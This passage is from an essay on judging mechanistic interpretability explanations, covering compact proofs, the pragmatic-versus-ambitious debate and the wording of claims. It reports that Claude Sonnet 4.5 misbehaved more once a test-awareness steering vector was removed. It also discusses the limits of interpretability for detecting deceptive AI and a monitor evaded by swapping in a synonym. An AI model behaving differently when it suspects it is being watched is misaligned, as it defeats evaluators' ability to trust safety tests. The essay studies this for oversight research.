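The last two rows show how a better explanation can improve a proof without lengthening it. Suppose the model's margin in favor of the right answer is the sum of two parts. In one case, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. In the other, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The margin is always at least 9, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, which doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the researcher knows that the second part depends mainly on the case, the proof can add its average in each case to the first part before taking the worst value. This total is 10 in both cases, and subtracting 1 for the remaining variation guarantees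 a margin of at least 9.

A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short, since brute force gives the highest guarantee without any understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in models whose attention more closely matched the simple form that the proof assumed.

A low guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. If a hundred small errors are each +1 or −1 at random, they usually add up to around 10 or −10, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that control attention separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, and the guarantee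 became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

The theorem is also about the model's accuracy, not the steps it takes to reach its answers. Two different descriptions of the same network might both lead to valid proofs, and we can't tell from the numbers whether the network contains other mechanisms that don't affect its answers.

### How far the proofs have scaled

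The method has since helped to judge a dispute over how neural networks combine permutations. Earlier studies had explained these networks in terms of matrices or cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from those explanations alone. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. This is good evidence that their explanation captures something the earlier ones left out, at least in those networks.

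Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared by many layers. On small language models trained to write children's stories, the resulting proof was informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Errors again accumulate across layers. If each layer can double any error it receives and the crosscoder adds an error of 0.1 at each layer, the error after ten layers can reach 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102.

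Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, because its features are easier to label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved an upper limit on how much a stand-in for part of GPT-2 can differ from the original over a range of paraphrases of a sentence. They found a substantial gap at every layer, and it grew toward the end of the network.

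Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced the guaranteed upper bound on its error by about 90%. But only two or three of the stand-in's 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest for every paraphrase. The paper attributes this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word. The method handles each layer separately, so it doesn't yet verify an explanation of a whole model.

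### Judging an explanation by its uses

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction. Nanda had led the 2023 analysis of modular addition, one of the best-known attempts to recover a network's complete algorithm. His team now thinks that nearly complete explanations of large models are far from achievable, and that partial understanding has produced most of the useful results. The team recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety, trying the simplest methods first, and adding complexity only when those fail.

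Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests for harmful behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They did not need to know the algorithm the model uses to recognize a test.

They still needed to know whether subtracting the vector made the model behave worse in general. If it did, the 8% would be a poor guide to how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Comparing the vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same size would help settle this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if it has no baseline.

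Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a model's activations. They found improvements on this measure hard to interpret. They learned more by testing a practical prediction, that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be largely false.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer's mistaken assumptions in place. A detailed view of the mechanism exposes many of those assumptions at once. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models, which may be very different.

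Gao responds to the worry that full understanding is impossible to measure by pointing to tests such as causal scrubbing. He says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field has a clear direction for improvement. He thinks it should give more credit to results that pass a stricter test, even when they look no more impressive than earlier ones.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a method that trains models with few connections. It explains some behaviors with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The earlier explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between names used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a behavior of roughly similar complexity. Gao notes that the comparison is imperfect, since his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. It is not yet known whether the method can explain an existing model.

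One commenter on Gao's post objected that a model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can fully explain a large model, but they don't show that stricter tests of partial explanations are pointless.

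The pragmatic approach also has a risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a chosen task, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. For example, Hewitt's vector for four tasks would have scored well on a benchmark for negative sentiment.

### Several virtues at once

Philosophers of science judge explanations by more than their fit to the data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judge explanations of neural networks by virtues such as accuracy, simplicity, precision and a description of causes. They think well of compact proofs because the method rewards many of these virtues together. A precise explanation allows a tighter guarantee, a simple one allows a shorter proof, and one that leaves out the causes will usually give no useful guarantee.

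*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The paper treats explanatory faithfulness as the goal of mechanistic interpretability.

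The virtues of an explanation can conflict, as in the table of proofs, where the most accurate proof is also the longest. They can also fail to favor either of two explanations. Suppose a network copies a bit into two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron is on. One explanation mentions only the first neuron, and another mentions only the second. Both reproduce every output, and they are equally simple. But further experiments refute both, because switching off either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, even though one of the explanations relies on that neuron.

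### When is a false mechanism good enough?

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about the steps that produce them. If someone described Zhong and colleagues' network with fixed attention as a Clock, they would correctly predict its answers to ordinary sums, but they would wrongly expect it to be able to add any two numbers using only one circle, whatever the distance between them.

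Nanda's team could accept such a description for a task that only involved ordinary sums, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject it as an account of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between these, treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions. It recommends that researchers report every explanation that answers those questions equally well. By this standard, the Clock description would be acceptable if the questions concerned only ordinary outputs, but not if they included what happens when circles are removed.

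The right standard therefore depends on the use. A probe that flags dangerous requests can be useful even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, as long as the probe works on the requests it will receive. Checking this requires testing the probe on unusual wording. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which the strongest features for a sentence about growing a culture concern pathogens, but replacing one word with a synonym brings up features about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on the pathogen features would block the first version and allow the second.

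Steering a model requires causal evidence at the strengths people will use, and checks for side effects. A false account of the algorithm's steps is much more likely to mislead engineers who want to edit a component or predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs.

Showing that a model will never do something requires the most proof. A high average score is not enough, because the dangerous cases may be rare. Even the 95.3% guarantee for the small transformers would allow almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences. No current method gives a guarantee of this kind for a large language model. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* concludes that errors in the available tools prevent very confident claims about what a model is hiding, but that interpretability can still be valuable as one of several safeguards.

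### Choosing the right verb

Much of the disagreement would matter less if researchers claimed only what their tests support. Readers could then decide whether the evidence is strong enough for their purpose.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations are *consistent with* algorithm A | A predicts the observation |
| The activations *favor* A over B | the observation is more likely under A than under B |
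| Quantity Q is *decodable* at this layer | a readout recovers Q on new inputs |
| Training *made* Q easier to decode | the readout does better than on comparable random networks |
| The network *uses* Q | changing Q within its natural range changes the output as predicted, and matched random changes do not |
| The network *implements* A | changing each of A's variables has the predicted effects on later variables and on the output, under a simple map that also works on new inputs |

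The word "uses" can still be ambiguous. It would be clearer to say that a direction like the one Che and Li tested in Llama "can produce" the behavior, and to reserve "depends on" for cases where removing a quantity disrupts the behavior. A study that finds a small effect should also report its size, because "uses" could mean that a quantity accounts for anything from 2% of a behavior to all of it.

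A researcher who says that a network implements an algorithm should specify the level of detail at which the claim holds. For Alpaca, the claim covers the comparison of a price with two bounds, but not the steps within each comparison. The researcher should also specify the range of inputs, since a network may use one method for small numbers and another for large ones. If a rival algorithm passes the same tests, the researcher should name both algorithms.

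Negative claims need evidence too. "The network does not use Q" is justified only if the experiment could have detected the network using it, as Darade and Thorat's patches could. When no version of an edit has any effect, "we found no effect of removing this direction" describes the result more accurately.
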